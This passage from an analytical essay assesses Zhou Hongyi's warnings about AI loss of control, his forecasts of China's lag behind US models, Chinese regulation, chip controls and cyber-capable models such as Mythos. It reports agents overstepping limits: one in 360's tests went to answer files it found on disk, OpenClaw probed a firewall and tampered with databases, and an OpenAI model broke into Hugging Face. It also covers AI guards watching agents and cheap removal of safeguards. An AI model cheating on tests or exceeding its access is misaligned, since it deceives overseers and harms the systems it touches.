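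His evidence comes largely from his own company, 360. In internal tests, an agent that discovered the answers in another folder on the disk would go to them first. Staff also tried OpenClaw, an agent program that can download software, use any permission it is given and write its own tools. Zhou said that inside the company's network it probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases. He gave no failure rates and did not compare models, so these examples show that agents do such things but cannot support his claim that every model tends to.

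Whether loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) is "certain" depends on what Zhou means by it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI in *人工智能风险相关术语研究* (2025), its glossary of AI risk terms. The glossary distinguishes between a system failing to work according to the rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. In the first sense, Zhou is surely right. If an agent oversteps in one task out of a thousand, a company that gives it 5,000 tasks has a better than 99 percent chance of seeing it overstep at least once. But the company can usually stop the agent and repair the damage. Zhou's argument does not show that people are certain to lose that ability, and he doubted that the results would be so severe today. He thought the stories now circulating might come true in two or three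 years if self-improvement turned out to be as powerful as people say.

His remedy was again to set AI against AI. He said that defenders should assume attackers have already got in, since they always will, and that only other AI systems can fight an AI that is out of control. He thought companies should assign AI guards to their thousands of agents, to watch them, halt them and shut down their sandboxes if necessary. But the guards have goals too, and if a strong goal can override moral training in every model, it could do so in a guard. A partial answer is to give guards narrow powers and leave the important decisions to people. 360 advertises this arrangement in its "sovereign AI operating system", which checks agents' permissions and requires human approval for key operations, according to 澎湃新闻's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026).

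### Who is pressing the accelerator

In the interview, Zhou complained about people who press the accelerator while calling for the brake. He said only "everyone", but the context makes it fairly clear that he meant the big American AI companies. Just before, he described them releasing new models to show that they were still ahead of China, then competing to reveal that their models were dangerous. He named OpenAI first, then Anthropic as following it, and Google, whose incident he suspected was closer to its own doing. He joked that a company would be embarrassed to call its model AGI if it hadn't seen the model run wild or play the hacker.

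Zhou thought the leaders calling for a slowdown wanted publicity and also had two political aims. In his view, they wanted rules strict enough to keep out latecomers, like nuclear powers promoting non-proliferation, and they wanted Washington to tighten sanctions on China and slow its open-source models. He offered no direct evidence for these motives. He added that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump had both opposed the calls for a slowdown.

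Zhou said that some people in China regarded AI safety as "Star Wars 2.0", a trick to lure China into stopping. The name refers to the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. He also suspected American motives, but he thought that loss of control was "not a lie", though less mysterious than the companies made it sound.

His charge of hypocrisy is fair when applied to executives who warn about their own products but speed up development anyway, unless they sincerely want rules that would bind everyone at once. It doesn't fit people who sign petitions and build no AI, though Zhou mentions open letters and petitions when he makes the charge.

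### A change of mind or a change of product

The simplest explanation for Zhou's stronger warnings is that AI changed. Agents that run for hours, Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in all came after his 2023 post, and he cites developments of this kind to explain them. In 2023 he associated the danger with conscious machines that were still some versions away, but by 2026 he saw it in products that companies were already installing.

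His advice changed much less. In February 2023, when he predicted a threatening self-awareness in AI, he also wanted full support for the technology and said that 360 was working on AI to detect AI-generated attacks. He was therefore already in favour of developing AI and buying security five weeks before he called it too early to worry. From 2024 onwards he asked for standards, evaluations, tolerant regulators and guard systems, but he did not ask anyone to slow down.

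360 sells most of what Zhou recommends. In June 2026, at the conference where he called for a Chinese Mythos, it launched an automated defence system and Tulongfeng, an AI system for finding software flaws. According to a company announcement on the Caijing website, Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105. By October, TMTPost's introduction gave the number found as over ten thousand. Also in June, in TMTPost's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026), Zhou predicted that the makers of large models would ruthlessly kill off traditional security companies, which gives a security company a strong reason to present itself as something new.

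360's business also changed. In March 2023 the company was demonstrating a chatbot and hoping to catch up with GPT-4. By October 2026 Zhou was saying that it would not compete in general-purpose models and would concentrate on agent platforms and AI security. He stressed the danger when 360 had protection to sell, after playing it down while promoting a model. He could still be right, since the systems did become more dangerous over the same years and a security company is well placed to notice. But the timing fits a commercial explanation about as well as a change of mind, and he has not yet given advice that would cost 360 money, such as telling customers to put off using agents until someone can control them.

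## China's lag and the race framing since 2023

360 has given up competing in general-purpose models, but other Chinese companies reached GPT-4's level sooner than Zhou predicted. By then the American companies had moved beyond GPT-4. Judging his estimates therefore requires knowing both when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 and how far Chinese models trail the frontier now.

| Date | What Zhou said | When it falls due | Result |
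|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | China will have world-leading chatbots in two to three years | February 2025 to February 2026 | Roughly right |
| 25 March 2023 | China is two to three years behind GPT-4 | March 2025 to March 2026 | Too pessimistic |
| 30 March 2023 | China is about two years behind GPT-4 | March 2025 | Too pessimistic |
| 13 June 2023 | He withdraws the two-year estimate | No date | Right to withdraw it |
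| 17 February 2024 | China is a year and a half behind GPT-4 | August 2025 | Too pessimistic |
| 23 February 2024 | The gap with the US will narrow within one or two years | February 2025 to February 2026 | Right |

When 360 launched its own model, Zhinao 4.0, Zhou recalled saying that ChatGPT was two years ahead and added, "now I want to take back that statement", Li reported for Jiemian News. He said Chinese models were already "on a par with GPT-3.5" (Lv, 2023, *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*). 360's shares rose about 5.5 percent that day. Eight months later, just after OpenAI showed Sora, he told Global Times that China was still a year and a half behind GPT-4. The two statements are compatible because in the first he compared Chinese models with GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT originally ran on, and in the second with GPT-4. But Zhou had reason to make the gap sound small when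 he was launching a model.

Within a week he was more hopeful. In Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024), he argued that China mainly lacked a sense of technical direction, and that Chinese teams learned fast once someone else had found the direction, especially if their rivals published papers or released their code.

### Matching GPT-4

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. The original version of GPT-4 scores about 126 (margin of error 119 to 130). DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese start-up DeepSeek on 20 January 2025, scores 139. A Chinese model had thus clearly passed GPT-4 by 22 months after its release, two months before the earliest date consistent with Zhou's March 2023 estimates.

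A Chinese model probably first matched GPT-4 well before that. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by at most 14 months since 2023, which would put the match by about May 2024. The date is approximate because the index has wide margins of error and companies release models at irregular intervals. If it is correct, Zhou's two-year estimate was about ten months too long, and the estimate he gave in February 2024 was further off, because the match was then only three months away.

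### Trailing the frontier

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) judged it about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. DeepSeek nevertheless acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

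The gap between DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. PortBench is private, so developers can't tune their models to it. Over nine benchmarks, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 12, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

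The gap looks much smaller when measured in percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. It also reports, citing Stanford, that American and Chinese models have traded the top spot in rankings several times since early 2025. Zhou's forecast of world-leading chatbots looks right by those rankings, but no Chinese model has ever led Epoch AI's index.

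In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had "caught up", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six. By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In late October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth, three points behind the leader, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* ("Chinese AI close behind the US").

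The outlook had worsened by 27 November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months. Most measurements of the lag in months fall between four and nine, so Chinese companies have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but have not reached it.

DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) did most of this. Neither China Daily nor the Associated Press lists 360 among the leading developers.

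How Chinese labs narrowed the gap is disputed. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts consider this only part of the explanation, and stresses the labs' efficiency. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a technique widely accepted in the industry. If distillation matters as much as US agencies believe, that supports Toner, Xiao and Ding's account of Chinese labs keeping up by building on the leaders' work.

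### China's rules and America's chip controls

Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, admitted that June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology, saw no sense in a pause because the research would then happen in China. No leading lab paused, so nobody can observe what a pause would have done. Two other attempts at restraint, one by China's government and one by the United States, offer some indirect evidence.

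On 11 April 2023, twelve days after Zhou's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. Companies would have to submit their systems for an official security assessment before offering them to the public. The systems' output would have to reflect "the core values of socialism" and contain no false information, and their training data could not be discriminatory. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots* that China was now limiting itself, although opponents of the pause had said that a pause would only benefit China.

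The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, was milder than the draft and took effect on 15 August 2023. It exempts organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment, though this covers most popular chatbots. Companies must take effective steps to make output more accurate, but no longer have to guarantee that it is true. The drafters also added the principle of giving equal weight to development and security, which fits Zhou's slogan.

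DeepSeek-R1 appeared 17 months after the rules took effect, so the rules did not stop Chinese companies from catching up. Zhou said in February 2024 that he didn't think regulation hindered AI. The rules set standards for training data, such as lawful sources, but put no limit on how powerful a model a company could train. The signatories of the pause letter wanted such a limit. The rules are better evidence against the claim that China would never restrain its own companies.

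American chip controls, which began in October 2022, limit the computing power Chinese developers have for training. The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Feith, who favours the controls, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. In July 2026 Chinese developers told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that they still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they reach through partners abroad, and that they spend a lot of engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

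A commentary in Lawfare calls the controls a cautionary tale because the gap narrowed during three years of tightening. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, replies in effect that the controls have been too loose. It argues that a shortage of computing power holds the Chinese labs back and that they have stayed close through loopholes and distillation. These views are compatible, since Chinese companies might have caught up completely if they could have bought any chip. Graylin thinks the policy "is working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

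Several Chinese developers also told him that a shortage of chips makes labs skimp on safety testing. They have an interest in saying this because they want more chips, but slowing a rival by force could plausibly have this effect.

If China could stay within months of the leaders with about a fifth of their computing power, a six-month pause was unlikely to leave any country permanently behind. But Zhou was partly right, because China stayed close by continuing to build.

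### Mythos and its Chinese rivals

Events in 2026 gave Zhou's slogan its strongest support. Anthropic decided that Mythos, its model that finds software flaws, was too dangerous for general release, and let selected organisations use it for defence through a programme called Glasswing. In June Zhou compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon for computer networks, according to a company announcement on the Caijing website. He warned of a "second one-way transparency", in which attackers would see the flaws in Chinese systems while the owners could not. In the first, foreign hackers had hidden in Chinese networks for years. He said China therefore needed its own Mythos to find the flaws in its systems first and repair them.

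A government that relied on Glasswing would depend on an American company for access. This is a concrete cybersecurity argument for Zhou's slogan that "not developing is the greatest insecurity", and it is better than the one he made in 2023.

360 responded with Tulongfeng, a team of agents that combines existing models, its security staff's experience and a database of known flaws. The company took this approach because Zhou did not want to copy the American method of using ever more computing power. He said Tulongfeng was as capable as Mythos. VUB's *Chinese cybersecurity vendor Qihoo 360 claims it’s built an AI bug-finder* reports that the company has also claimed it is better.

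The figures 360 published cannot establish either claim. Of the 3,432 flaws that 360 counted by June, regulators had confirmed 105, about 3 percent. Some of the others may have been waiting for review, and 360 says China's national vulnerability database rated several of the flaws as high-risk. The announcement includes no other outside assessment and no test of Tulongfeng and Mythos on the same software. A raw count of flaws also depends heavily on how much software a company searches.

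Other Chinese companies provide better evidence that China is catching up. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, to be four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two models the institute named, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still showed a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best models. Given 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

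By September 2026, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back only five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite this in a joint report from November 2026 and conclude that the US can no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

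China now has something like its own Mythos, though apparently not from 360. It gives Chinese defenders a tool that Zhou said they needed, but it is also available to anyone else, including people who want to attack China. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

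### What Chinese officials say now

The best objection to Zhou's slogan is that AI developers created the newest dangers. Frontier companies built both Mythos and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and stopping work in China would not have caused either. Zhou now calls loss of control inevitable, and Chinese officials have begun to warn of it too.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as MIRI quotes him. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment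 called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's article *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The 2023 measures already cover training data and release, so how much the new standards add will depend on their wording.

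Official worry has so far changed little in the labs. Graylin found that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as obeying government rules, and that regulators still care most about politically sensitive content. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. The Associated Press notes that China's top leaders also continue to call for faster AI development. They want to build quickly and control the risks, which is closer to what Zhou says today than to the pause letter.

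### Whether there is a race, and whether anyone must run it

Other Americans have made Zhou's argument with the countries reversed since Sam Altman did. The House committees fear that cheap Chinese models will become as hard to remove as Huawei's network equipment, and their first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead because it thinks the Chinese Communist Party would use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as models that make it easier to turn software flaws into weapons. Each country can point to the other's existing models and is building new ones in response.

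Anthropic's argument, unlike Zhou's, depends on what kind of government gets the technology. It gives people who agree with it a reason to want a particular country to lead, but it gives China no reason to stop developing AI.

Some researchers doubt that the United States and China are running the same race. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from USCC, a commission that advises Congress, says that leading American labs have bet on enormous computing power, while China has organised itself around open models and rapid use across the economy. Chinese labs told Graylin that by AGI they mean a system "smart enough to do human work", and that it is one long-term goal among several. This weakens the idea that both countries are racing towards a single goal, but their labs still compete, since Moonshot AI and DeepSeek clearly want to top the same rankings as OpenAI.

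Other critics accept that countries may compete but object to treating it as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation between countries harder. Hinton's objection to the pause is an example. He was as worried about AI as most of the signatories, yet he rejected the pause because he believed China would carry on.

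AI labs also face pressure from rivals in their own country. Four American companies pushed Kimi K3 from third place to ninth in about two months, and they were competing with one another as well as with Moonshot AI. If China had stopped in 2023, OpenAI would still have had to compete with Anthropic and Google. The pause letter's description of a race between labs fits these events at least as well as Zhou's account of a contest between countries.

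A lead also seems to provide less security than the race framing implies, if a rival can match a model like Mythos in five months and release its own for free. But a lead of a few months may soon matter more than it used to. CFR suggests that the American lead could be widening because US companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. If so, falling behind becomes more dangerous, as Zhou argued, but so does the race, because people have less time to find out what each model can do before the next one arrives.
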